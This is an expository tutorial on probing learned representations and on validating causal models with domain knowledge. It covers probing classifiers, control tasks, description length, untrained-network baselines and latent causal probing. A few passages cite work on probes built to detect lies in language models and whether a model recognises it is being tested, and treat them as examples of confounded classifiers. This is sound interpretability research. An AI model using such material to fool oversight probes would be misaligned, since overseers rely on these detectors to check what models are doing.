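# Probing learned representations against domain knowledge, and checking inferred latent causes

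## What is being checked: representations, latent causes and two kinds of probe

Probing a learned representation means testing whether a trained model's internal values encode a concept that people already understand. Validating a causal model with domain knowledge means testing whether the model reproduces known effects. The first practice comes from deep learning and the second from causal inference. Both often involve variables that the data doesn't record, because a neural network learns variables that nobody specified and a causal analysis may posit unobserved causes. Checking these variables therefore requires knowledge from outside the data.

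### Representations

A representation is the set of numbers that a trained model computes internally for one input. For example, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in a picture. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. This one has 12 layers, and at every layer each token is a list of 768 numbers. One extra token, the CLS token, gathers evidence from the whole image for the final answer, a count from 1 to 10. Huang and Chang chose the pictures and the right answers, but training determined what the 768 numbers would stand for.

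A concept may correspond to a direction across the numbers in such a list rather than to any single number. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) retells the classic example, in which subtracting the numbers for "queen" from those for "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting those for "woman" from those for "man". This suggests a direction for gender, but the pattern is less consistent than the example implies. GloVe, a well-known set of word representations, scored 75% on analogy tests of this kind but below 30% on a larger set.

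### A causal model of a lawn

The standard teaching example for causal models has five variables. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, rain and the sprinkler each wet the ground, and wet ground is slippery. *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) uses a pavement as the ground, and *Quantitative probing* (Grünbaum, Stern and Lang, 2023) uses a lawn.

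```
             Season
            /      \
           v        v
     Sprinkler     Rain
            \      /
             v    v
            Wet lawn
               |
               v
         Slippery lawn
```

Each arrow marks a direct cause, meaning that changing the variable at its tail, with all the others held fixed, can change the variable at its head. The missing arrows are assumptions too. There is none from season to slippery lawn, so we are assuming that the season makes the lawn slippery only by making it wet.

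A structural causal model adds a rule for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and some noise:

```
season    = f1(noise1)
rain      = f2(season, noise2)
sprinkler = f3(season, noise3)
wet       = f4(sprinkler, rain, noise4)
slippery  = f5(wet, noise5)
```

Keeping the rules separate lets us change one without changing the others, which is called an intervention. To represent turning the sprinkler on, written do(sprinkler = on), we replace the sprinkler's rule with "sprinkler = on" and recompute everything downstream. This removes the arrow from season to sprinkler. Someone who finds the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who switched it on has learned nothing about the weather by doing so. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models* also draws this contrast between observing and intervening.

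An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all days are in a dry season and half in a rainy one. The sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 20% of rainy-season days. Rain falls on 10% of dry-season days and 70% of rainy-season days. The lawn is wet exactly when the sprinkler ran or rain fell.

Compare, first, the days on which the sprinkler happened to run with the days on which it did not. With the sprinkler the lawn is always wet. Without it the lawn is wet only if it rained, and because most sprinkler-free days belong to the rainy season, that happens on 58% of them (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1). The difference is 0.42. Now let someone set the sprinkler by hand, whatever the season. With the sprinkler on, the lawn is again always wet. With it off, the lawn is wet on 40% of days, the overall rate of rain. So

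P(wet | do(sprinkler = on)) − P(wet | do(sprinkler = off)) = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

This quantity is the average treatment effect (ATE), the mean change in an outcome when a treatment variable takes one value instead of another. The season influences both the sprinkler and, through rain, the lawn, and this confounding made the raw comparison differ from the ATE by 0.18.

If nobody recorded the season, it becomes a latent cause, one that influences the data but does not appear in them. Pearl shows that the sprinkler's effect on wetness can still be recovered if rain was recorded. The sprinkler's effect is 0 on rainy days and 1 on rainless days, and weighting these by how common such days are gives the correct overall effect, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If rain was not recorded either, the remaining data do not determine the effect.

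The text that language models learn from also has latent causes. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) studies a language model trained on short programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. The training text contains the starting grid, the final grid and the commands, but not the grids in between. Each command acts on one of these unseen grids, and a model that kept track of them could predict the next command better. If part of the model's representation turns out to follow the unseen grids, someone may propose it as a measurement of them. A coordinate or block of a representation proposed in this way is a learned variable. Causal representation learning is the wider field that tries to find such variables. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) defines it as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations such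 as pixels. Most earlier work on causality took the variables as given.

### Why a held-out test set does not validate a causal model

A simple and very general check for ordinary predictors is to fit the model to part of the data and score it on the rest. Grünbaum and colleagues attribute the strength of this check to one assumption, that the test cases and all future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the average test error is a fair estimate of future error, whatever the model's internal structure. But the purpose of a causal model is to predict what happens after an intervention, which changes the distribution and so breaks the assumption.

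In the lawn example, which uses invented numbers, rain falls on 22% of the days when the sprinkler runs. A predictor that has learned this figure passes any held-out test because the figure is correct. Then the owner puts the sprinkler on a daily timer. Rain now falls on 40% of sprinkler days, so the predictor's estimate is far too low, even though the weather hasn't changed. Schölkopf and colleagues give a real example from Europe, where the number of storks predicts human birth rates reasonably well, but changing the number of storks would not affect births.

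A larger test set does not help. Suppose a second analyst draws the arrow between season and sprinkler backwards, so that the sprinkler causes the season and the season causes rain. Pearl states a theorem, due to Verma and Pearl, that two causal graphs can generate exactly the same observational distributions if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. Reversing this arrow preserves both. The two models therefore fit all observational data equally well, including held-out data. But the wrong model gives the sprinkler an effect of −0.36 on rain (0.22 − 0.58), where the true effect is zero, and 0.42 on wetness, where the true effect is 0.6.

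Held-out data from an experiment would distinguish the two models, but analysts often use causal models because an experiment would be costly or harmful. Here, we can rule out the second model because everyone knows sprinklers do not cause rain.

### Domain knowledge and the two meanings of "probe"

That piece of common sense is domain knowledge, which is what people know about the subject independently of the model being tested. The simplest form is a label, such as a person's note of the season beside each photograph of the lawn. Another form is a known effect, which need not be a precise number. For example, knowing that the sprinkler makes the lawn wetter gives only the sign of an ATE. Physical laws are a stricter form because they fix how a whole set of quantities depend on one another.

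In epidemiology, an outcome that the treatment is known not to affect is called a negative control. *Comparative effectiveness of two first-line, ICI-based regimens for advanced HCC*, a study of immunotherapies for liver cancer, uses knee arthritis as a negative control. The drugs should not affect it, so an apparent effect would suggest bias in the analysis. To detect confounding, the negative control must be affected by the same unmeasured confounders as the variable of interest, according to the guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them*.

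Even then, the inference can fail. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's caveats, warns that the effect of interest may be unconfounded even when the negative control is biased, and may be confounded even when the control is unbiased. In the lawn example, if the season is not recorded, the sprinkler and rain have an association of −0.36. This is a clear sign of confounding, yet the rain-adjusted estimate of the sprinkler's effect on wetness is exactly right.

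The word "probe" refers to two different ways of using this knowledge. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used it for a small classifier that predicts a label from the numbers in one layer of a trained network, which stays frozen. They compare these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Grünbaum and colleagues use the word for a causal effect, other than the one under study, whose value or sign an expert can state beforehand. For example, if a causal model of the lawn is meant to estimate the sprinkler's effect on slipperiness (the target effect), the sprinkler's effect on wetness can serve as a probe.

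The two kinds of probe are called probing classifiers and quantitative probes. A probing classifier is trained to examine a representation. A quantitative probe is a known answer that a causal model either reproduces or misses, and it needs no training. Grünbaum and colleagues distinguish quantitative probes from what they call qualitative knowledge, meaning which arrows must or must not be in the graph. An algorithm that searches for the graph can take qualitative knowledge as an input, but the size of an effect has no obvious place in the fitting procedure, so it is used as a test afterwards.

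### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A researcher might report that a network trained to predict from photographs whether a lawn is slippery "represents the season". This claim could mean any of four things, each requiring different evidence.

| Claim | Check that bears on it |
|---|---|
| A classifier can decode the season from a layer | Accuracy of a probing classifier on photographs outside its training set |
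| The network learned the season; the probing classifier did not supply it | The same classifier on an untrained network, or with random labels |
| The network uses the season | Altering the encoded season and measuring the change in the output |
| A learned variable corresponds to the season as a cause in the world | Comparison with recorded values of the cause or, failing those, with its known effects |

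Published work often switches between these meanings. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims about the internals of models in 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. They attribute this to unsettled vocabulary, in which verbs like "encodes" have several meanings, and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

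Decoding is the least demanding test. When Alain and Bengio attached probing classifiers to ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they probed. Later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than the photograph itself, but they can make that information easier for a simple classifier to use. The result also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at identifying which squares held black pieces and which held white, but 99% accurate at identifying which held the player's pieces and which held the opponent's.

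A classifier can reach high accuracy for reasons other than what the model learned. Alain and Bengio's classifiers cut the error from 8% to 2% using the random layers of a small handwritten-digit network that had not yet been trained, and so had learned nothing about digits. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that if the classifier is powerful enough, a positive result may reflect its expressive power and not the representation. Jin and Rinard describe three causal paths by which a latent variable can raise the measured accuracy. It can shape the text the model learned from, determine the labels used to train the classifier, or determine the labels used to score it. Only the first path bears on what the model learned.

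Reading a concept from a network's representations does not establish that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between classifier and network a main limitation of the method, since the classifier is trained without regard to the network's original task. Huang and Chang tested for use by copying tokens from the processing of one image into the processing of another (activation patching). In the last layers of their counting network, classifiers read the number of objects from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, classifiers were much less accurate on the same kind of token, yet a replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2. Showing that a network uses a representation therefore does not establish that the concept is linearly readable, because the network can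 depend on activations from which a linear classifier recovers little.

Philosophers tend to include use in the definition of "representation". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the printer's, but it represents only the streets, because its owner uses only the information about the streets to get around. Here the word means just the numbers inside a model, as it does in machine learning, so whether the model uses the information they carry still has to be tested.

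Showing that a representation corresponds to a cause in the world requires an argument about more than the network. The cause must be identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions are enough to determine it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. No method can then recover either one separately, however well the result predicts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) ran a related check, with a physical law as the domain knowledge, on a model that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. When the model was fine-tuned on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet, its predictions fitted a nonsensical law instead of Newton's.

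Newton's law made that test possible. When a latent cause has no such law and no recorded values, one can still put the learned variable in its place in a causal model and check whether the model reproduces the known effects. This extends the method of Grünbaum and colleagues, who defined quantitative probes for effects between observed variables. The extension makes a failure harder to interpret, because a missed effect may come from a wrong graph or from a learned variable that measures something other than the latent cause.

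## Training a classifier to test for a known concept

When a learned variable fails to reproduce a known effect, the representation may never have encoded the concept. The usual way to check is to train a probing classifier. Each step, from labelling the inputs to scoring the classifier, is simple to carry out but easy to get wrong, and most of the work is in interpreting the score.

### Labels, layers and token positions

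Whether a classifier finds a concept in a network can depend on how the researcher defines that concept. Suppose a researcher tests whether a layer of the network that predicts slippery lawns from photographs encodes the season. Season could mean the date of the photograph or the state of the plants, which may not match in a mild November. In the Othello model, squares were hard to classify as black or white but easy to classify as "mine" or "yours". Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only when it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the evaluation data.

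If the concept is a quantity, the researcher fits a regressor instead of a classifier. The regressor's target needs care if the quantity is cyclic. Two of the studies that Lee and colleagues survey found that language models represent the days of the week and the months on a circle. A linear regressor trained to predict the month as a number from 1 to 12 does badly on a circle, because December and January are adjacent in the representation but eleven apart in the labels. Predicting the sine and cosine of the month's angle on the circle avoids this problem.

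A language model computes a list of numbers for every token at every layer, so the researcher also has to choose which lists to give the classifier. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because the network has processed the whole sentence by then. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) averages the lists over all tokens.

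The position at which activations are read affects what a classifier's success means. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had models work through nested true/false expressions one step at a time. They read the activations just before each result appeared, because one token later the answer would have been in the text. They also used a geometric measure of how easily a plane separates the "true" cases from the "false" ones, which requires no trained classifier. This measure peaked just before the model wrote a result and then fell, while trained classifiers stayed accurate long afterwards. High accuracy at a late position therefore does not show when the model computed the result.

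No rule determines in advance which layer is best to probe. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained linear classifiers on every layer of two language models to tell which demographic group a sentence mentions, for four attributes. The last layer was never the best, and in five of the eight model-attribute pairs the best was layer 1 or 2, which makes sense for a concept that a single word reveals. Scanning all layers takes little compute, but the best of many scores tends to overestimate how well the probe performs. Researchers therefore have to either choose the layer using separate development data or adjust the significance test for the number of layers tried.

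### Splitting the data

A random split is safe only if the examples are unrelated. If the same garden appears in forty photographs, some will end up in the training set and some in the test set, and the classifier can score well by recognising the garden. All photographs of one garden should therefore go in the same set. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) makes it a general rule to split by the unit that related rows share, such as a court, a code repository or a contest, and never by row. It assigns units using a fixed hash of their names, because a seeded shuffle silently changes the split when the dataset grows.

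Leakage can also lower a score. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a classifier to detect when a passage contradicts what a language model remembers. Each example came in two versions, one with a conflict and one without. Splitting the data by row gave 24% accuracy at one layer, where guessing gives 50%. Many test rows had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label, so the classifier confidently gave the wrong answer. Keeping both versions of each example on the same side of the split gave 56% accuracy.

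### Linear or nonlinear

The two common choices are a linear classifier and a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network. For a representation h, they compute

```
linear:            softmax(A h + b)
one hidden layer:  softmax(W2 g(W1 h))
```

where g sets negative numbers to zero and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The case for the linear version is that it can do little work of its own. If it succeeds, the representation has already laid the concept out in a simple form.

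A linear classifier may miss a concept that the network holds in a form it can't read. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used the activations of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to predict its final answers to multiple-choice questions. A linear classifier reached 31.85% accuracy, slightly better than chance. A classifier with an attention mechanism, which learns how to weight the tokens, reached 87.98%. When trained on random labels, the attention classifier did no better than chance, so it was probably not solving the questions by itself.

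*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* offers a principle for choosing between such families. If two networks end in a linear output layer and give identical scores on every input, then under mild conditions their last hidden representations can differ only by an invertible affine map, h′ = Mh + c, which stretches, rotates or shifts the coordinates. The networks' behaviour gives no reason to prefer either set of coordinates, so a family of classifiers that can detect a concept in one should also be able to detect it in the other. For every function f of h in the family, the family should therefore also contain the function that gives the same scores from h′.

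The paper also requires the family to be simple, in the sense of being a finite-dimensional linear space. This means that sums and multiples of its members stay in the family, and a fixed number of coefficients describes each member. The paper then proves that the only nonzero families meeting both requirements are those consisting of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear classifiers are degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of coordinates, which can express that two things occur together.

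For a representation of 768 numbers, a linear score has 769 coefficients, while a full quadratic score has 296,065. The paper therefore limits the quadratic part to a few products of linear functions of the representation. This restriction still holds after a change of coordinates. On a task that required comparing tokens, one such product raised the AUC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points over a linear classifier. AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

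The symmetry in this argument holds at the final layer, but extending it to earlier layers is a design choice. Stability under affine maps also doesn't rule out multilayer perceptrons. A perceptron with a fixed number of hidden units stays in its family when the coordinates change, because its first layer can absorb the change. It fails the other requirement, because the sum of two such perceptrons may need twice as many hidden units. A researcher who limits complexity in another way, such as by keeping the hidden layer small, can still reasonably use one.

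It makes sense to fit a linear classifier first and then a small nonlinear one. A large gap in their performance is informative if the controls below show that it isn't due to the nonlinear classifier's own capacity to learn the concept.

### Fitting and reporting

A standard objective for fitting the classifier to a yes-or-no concept, used in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, is to minimise

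```
−(1/N) Σ log p(y_i | h_i) + λ ‖w‖²
```

The sum rewards high probabilities for the correct labels, and the penalty keeps the weights w small. The researcher tunes λ on development data and uses the test data only once. The penalty depends on the scale of the coordinates, so researchers commonly standardise each coordinate first.

The result is usually an R² when the concept is a quantity, and an accuracy or an AUC when it is a category. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the regressor's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the mean, so an R² of 0 means the regressor did no better than predicting the mean.

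The minimum baseline for a classifier's accuracy is the share of the most common class, since always guessing that class would match it. If 90% of the photographs show summer, for example, an accuracy of 90% is unimpressive. A more demanding baseline is a classifier trained only on the raw input. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tried to predict which capabilities a query requires from a language model's activations, using 220 queries whose wording pointed to the wrong answer. Classifiers trained on the activations reached 79%, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used word sequences or sentence embeddings. For one of its tasks, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* requires in advance that the classifier trained on activations beat one based on word frequencies by at least 10 points.

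### Control tasks and selectivity

Input baselines do not measure how much the classifier could have learned on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a task that the network cannot have learned. They studied ELMo, an early language model whose representation of a word depends on the sentence around it. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so if "run" drew "adjective", it was tagged as an adjective in every sentence.

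Nothing about grammar helps with this task. The classifier has to identify the word from its representation and memorise the tag that goes with it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For the linear classifier on ELMo's first contextual layer it was

97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points,

and for a perceptron with one hidden layer of 1,000 units it was

97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points.

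The perceptron is only 0.1 points more accurate on real tags, and it memorises arbitrary tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the perceptron more selective.

| Classifier | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
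| Same, with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain such classifiers, but it did not help here. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 helped, and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

Considering selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear classifiers were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself, which helps with both part-of-speech tagging and the control task. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy does not show that it represents parts of speech better.

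*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to the design of control tasks, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same tag in the control task. The best model for the control task would simply memorise each word's tag, which makes the task an odd comparison for a grammatical one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. It was the least selective method tested, although other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the classifier alone, since a representation that makes words easy to recognise also contributes.

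Selectivity is best treated as a warning about a particular pairing of classifier and representation. It does not measure how much information the network encodes, and subtracting the control score does not give a corrected accuracy.

Control tasks remain standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents them as the baseline for a classifier's accuracy. The choice of what to randomise has changed, however. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains classifiers to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels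 among the states at each position. All 50 classifiers at the main layers had positive selectivity against the shuffled labels, averaging 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

A control task has to suit the way the data are split into training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang's control task could work because most words in the test sentences also occurred in the training sentences. If a researcher splits lawn photographs by garden and then assigns each garden a random season, no classifier can predict the test gardens' labels better than chance, and selectivity looks excellent only because the control task is impossible. The random labels must be assigned by something that appears in both sets, such as the type of grass or the camera.

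### Description length

A classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how hard it was to predict the labels from the representations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) also measures this difficulty, as the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the representations. Fewer bits are needed when the representations organise the concept clearly.

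Their online code works in blocks. The sender transmits the first block of labels with no help from a classifier, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both sides then train the same classifier on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the classifier gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident mistakes expensive. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels remain. With block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, where n is the number of labels, the total is

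```
L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their representations)
```

where p_i is the classifier trained on the first t_i examples. Voita and Titov set the boundaries at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time up to 100%.

The code is shorter when the classifier can learn the labels from fewer examples. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, split into blocks ending at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. On one representation, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block, 0.9 in the third and 0.95 in the last. Those blocks take 32, 30 and 44 bits, for a total of about 207. On another representation, the classifier stays at 0.5 until it has seen 400 examples and then also reaches 0.95, for a total of 100 + 100 + 200 + 44 = 444 bits. A test after training on 400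 examples would not distinguish the two representations, even though the second needed more data before its structure became usable.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a larger perceptron. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302). On the first contextual layer, the code lengths were 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. They also tried ten classifier settings on the lowest layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

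Computing the online code length only requires training a standard classifier several times on growing subsets of the data. The length depends on the number of labels, n, and the number of classes, K, so code lengths are comparable only on the same labelled data. To compare across tasks, Voita and Titov also divide the length of the uniform code, n log₂ K, by the length achieved. On the first contextual layer, this ratio is 53 for the real tags and about 10 for the random tags.

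### The same classifier on an untrained network

Random labels test the classifier's capacity to memorise, while random weights test how much of the score comes from the input and the network's architecture without any training. To run the random-weights test, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones and repeats the procedure with the same architecture, labels, split and classifier.

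Accuracy alone can hide the effect of training. When Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained network on top of ELMo's word-level layer, a linear classifier labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained one, which suggests that the classifier on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

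Voita and Titov compared trained and random weights on seven tasks, randomising all of ELMo's weights above the word level. The gap varied by task. On the first contextual layer, accuracy for parts of speech was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones. For labelling phrases, accuracy was 86.4% with trained weights and 77.6% with random ones, and the code lengths were 570 and 1,081 kilobits respectively. Both versions kept the trained word-level layer, so the comparison isolates what training added in the layers that combine words. Randomising the whole network would also include what training added at the word level.

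*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the baseline into a statistical test. Its name comes from a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-imaging software found signs of social perception in a dead fish. The paper's counterpart is BERT, another language model, with entirely random weights. From its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple classifier could predict whether the sentiment was positive or negative better than chance. The remedy is to repeat the analysis on many randomised networks and ask how often they match the trained network's score. If K randomised networks produce m scores at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

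p = (m + 1) / (K + 1).

With 100 repetitions, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0099, and a Bonferroni correction for testing 21 layers raises that minimum to 0.21. Testing many layers therefore requires many more repetitions.

A fully randomised network is an easy baseline to beat, as the paper notes. Reinitialising one block of the network, or using a partly trained checkpoint, gives more specific evidence about where and when the concept appeared. Another kind of baseline keeps the training but changes the causal rules that determine the labels.

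Researchers usually fit a new classifier to each checkpoint, so a difference between checkpoints may come from the classifier instead of the representation. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) avoid this by drawing random directions once and never training them, so any change must come from the representation. They tracked how well these directions reflected which examples would be hard for the finished model. The match improved during training when the networks estimated surface angles or filled in missing parts of images, but stayed near its initial level when they classified images. The fixed directions find much less than a fitted classifier would, so they can complement one but not replace it.

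### When a positive result is wrong

A classifier that passes these controls may still be detecting the wrong concept. If every summer photograph in the dataset was taken at noon, a classifier trained on season may have learned to detect brightness instead. The random-label control does not reveal this because the representation does encode brightness, and comparison with an untrained network does not reveal it either if training made brightness easier to detect.

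*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case involving classifiers meant to detect whether a statement is true. In the training data, the truth always determined the answer that the instructions prescribed, and vice versa. A classifier could learn either one and get the same score on any test set from the same source. The only way to find out which one it learned is to test it on cases where the two disagree.

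*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) deliberately builds such cases. A language model usually assigns higher probability to true statements, so one test set reverses this relationship by first giving the model context that makes wrong answers more likely. In other test sets, truth conflicts with the belief of a character the model is playing, or with following instructions. Reversed data also help show why a classifier fails. A classifier that has learned nothing useful scores about 50% on them, while one that has learned the confounding concept scores well below that.

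Breaking the correlation before training is better still. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines classifiers meant to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Test prompts tend to look like benchmark questions and ordinary prompts like casual messages, so a classifier can reach nearly 100% accuracy from format alone. The paper therefore adds casually written tests and ordinary requests written like benchmarks, so that format no longer predicts the label. *CG-Probes* (2026) similarly pairs each patient's question to a hospital with a higher-graded one on the same topic, because a classifier could otherwise infer the grade from the topic, such as liver metastases or parking.

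A near-perfect score is a reason to suspect that the classifier is detecting something other than the concept. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a classifier on caption embeddings had an AUC of 0.996. The two classes had come through different data pipelines, and the AUC fell to 0.730 once both were presented the same way. Grouped splitting would not have caught this, because the difference in presentation was the same in the training and test data. When the labels distinguish two sets of texts, *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends reporting both a random-label control and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets.

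A small sample can produce a high score even when the researcher can't name a correlated concept that would explain it. Yen applied the classifier trained on contradictory passages, without retraining, to a related failure. When a language model split biographies containing a wrong date into separate claims, it sometimes restored the correct date instead of copying the one in the text. On 108 restored and 62 copied dates, the classifier's AUC reached 0.98 at the last layer. But the AUCs of 95% of random directions at that layer ranged from 0.09 to 0.91, and flipping the sign of a direction with an AUC of 0.09 gives an AUC of 0.91. After correction for testing 21 layers, only the last layer beat the random directions, and only under two of the three ways Yen drew them. This leaves little evidence that the two failures share a mechanism.

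### When a null result is wrong

A score near chance is weak evidence that the concept is absent. *Excess Separability* notes that, for a linear classifier, such a score shows only that the concept is not linearly decodable at the chosen place. A researcher who had tried only the linear classifier on DeepSeek-R1 might have concluded that the activations contained almost no information about the coming answer.

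A classifier trained on too little data can also miss a concept that the model represents. Hai and Li worked out how much data linear classifiers need to detect gender, race, religion and age in six language models. When every sentence named a group, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences named a group, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73. The models were the same, but the other sentences had random labels, which diluted the signal.

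Their analysis treats the check as a statistical test with three inputs. The share of texts that carry the concept is α. The number of held-out texts, half from each class, is n. The separation s is the distance between the centres of the two classes, measured in standard deviations within a class. When the signal is weak, the smallest share that the test can reliably detect is

```
α* ≈ 2.05 (z_{1−δ} + z_{1−γ}) / (s √n)
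```

where δ is the accepted rate of false alarms, γ the accepted rate of misses, and z the corresponding quantile of the normal distribution. For 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842. With s = 1 and n = 300, the formula gives α* ≈ 2.05 × 2.487 / 17.32 ≈ 0.29, so about 88 of the 300 texts must carry the concept. If only 10% of texts carry it, the researcher needs about 2,600.

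The weak-signal formula is too optimistic when the classes are far apart. Above a separation of about 6, the classifier already ranks nearly all the informative texts correctly, and further separation cannot help with texts that contain no information. The threshold for a 50% chance of detection is then approximately 1.645 / √(3n), whatever the value of s. With 300 texts, that is 0.055, or about 16 texts, whereas the weak-signal formula with s = 10 would give 0.019, or 6 texts. Hai and Li measured separations between 8 and 40 in their template sentences, so the 1.645 / √(3n) threshold applies to them.

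Both thresholds assume the best possible classifier. In simulations with a known separation, classifiers that had to learn from the data needed a share about 2 to 2.5 times as large. Cross-validation adds further noise, because each example's score comes from a classifier trained on most of the others. Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise and found that the AUC varied 17% to 31% more than the textbook formula predicts, so they widened the test's margin by 40%. With 300 texts, an AUC must then exceed about 0.577 to count as a detection, compared with 0.555 under the textbook margin.

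## Separating what the model learned from what the probe learned

A probe that beats the random-label and untrained-network controls may still have learned the concept itself. Training may teach a language model to keep an accurate record of the text it has read without representing what the text describes, and a probe given enough labelled examples may then learn the concept from that record. The untrained-network control does not rule this out, because an untrained network keeps a poorer record of the text. The random-label control does not rule it out either, because there is no rule connecting the record to random labels for the probe to learn.

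In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) named this the syntactic record hypothesis and found a way to test it. A year later, they turned the test into a general method called latent causal probing.

### Changing what the commands mean

The 2023 study used the robot on the 8 × 8 grid. Its programs use five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. The training set held 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands, each preceded by five pairs of starting and final grids. A language model with 350 million parameters learned to write programs from this text, and by the end of training 92.4% of its programs for new pairs of grids were correct. Jin and Rinard averaged its activations over the layers and trained classifiers to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced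 an obstacle. The score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies, and a two-layer perceptron reached 82.3%.

The perceptron could get such a score if the activations encode where the robot is. It could also do so if they encode only the starting grids and the commands so far, by learning to carry out the commands itself. To tell these cases apart, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the activations but changed what the commands do. They ran every program again under the new meanings, labelled the old activations with the new positions and directions, and trained a new classifier.

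If the activations hold only a record, the new classifier should learn the new meanings about as easily as the real ones, since "turn left" is an arbitrary symbol either way. If the activations encode the robot's real state, the new classifier has to work back from that state to a different one, so it should do worse.

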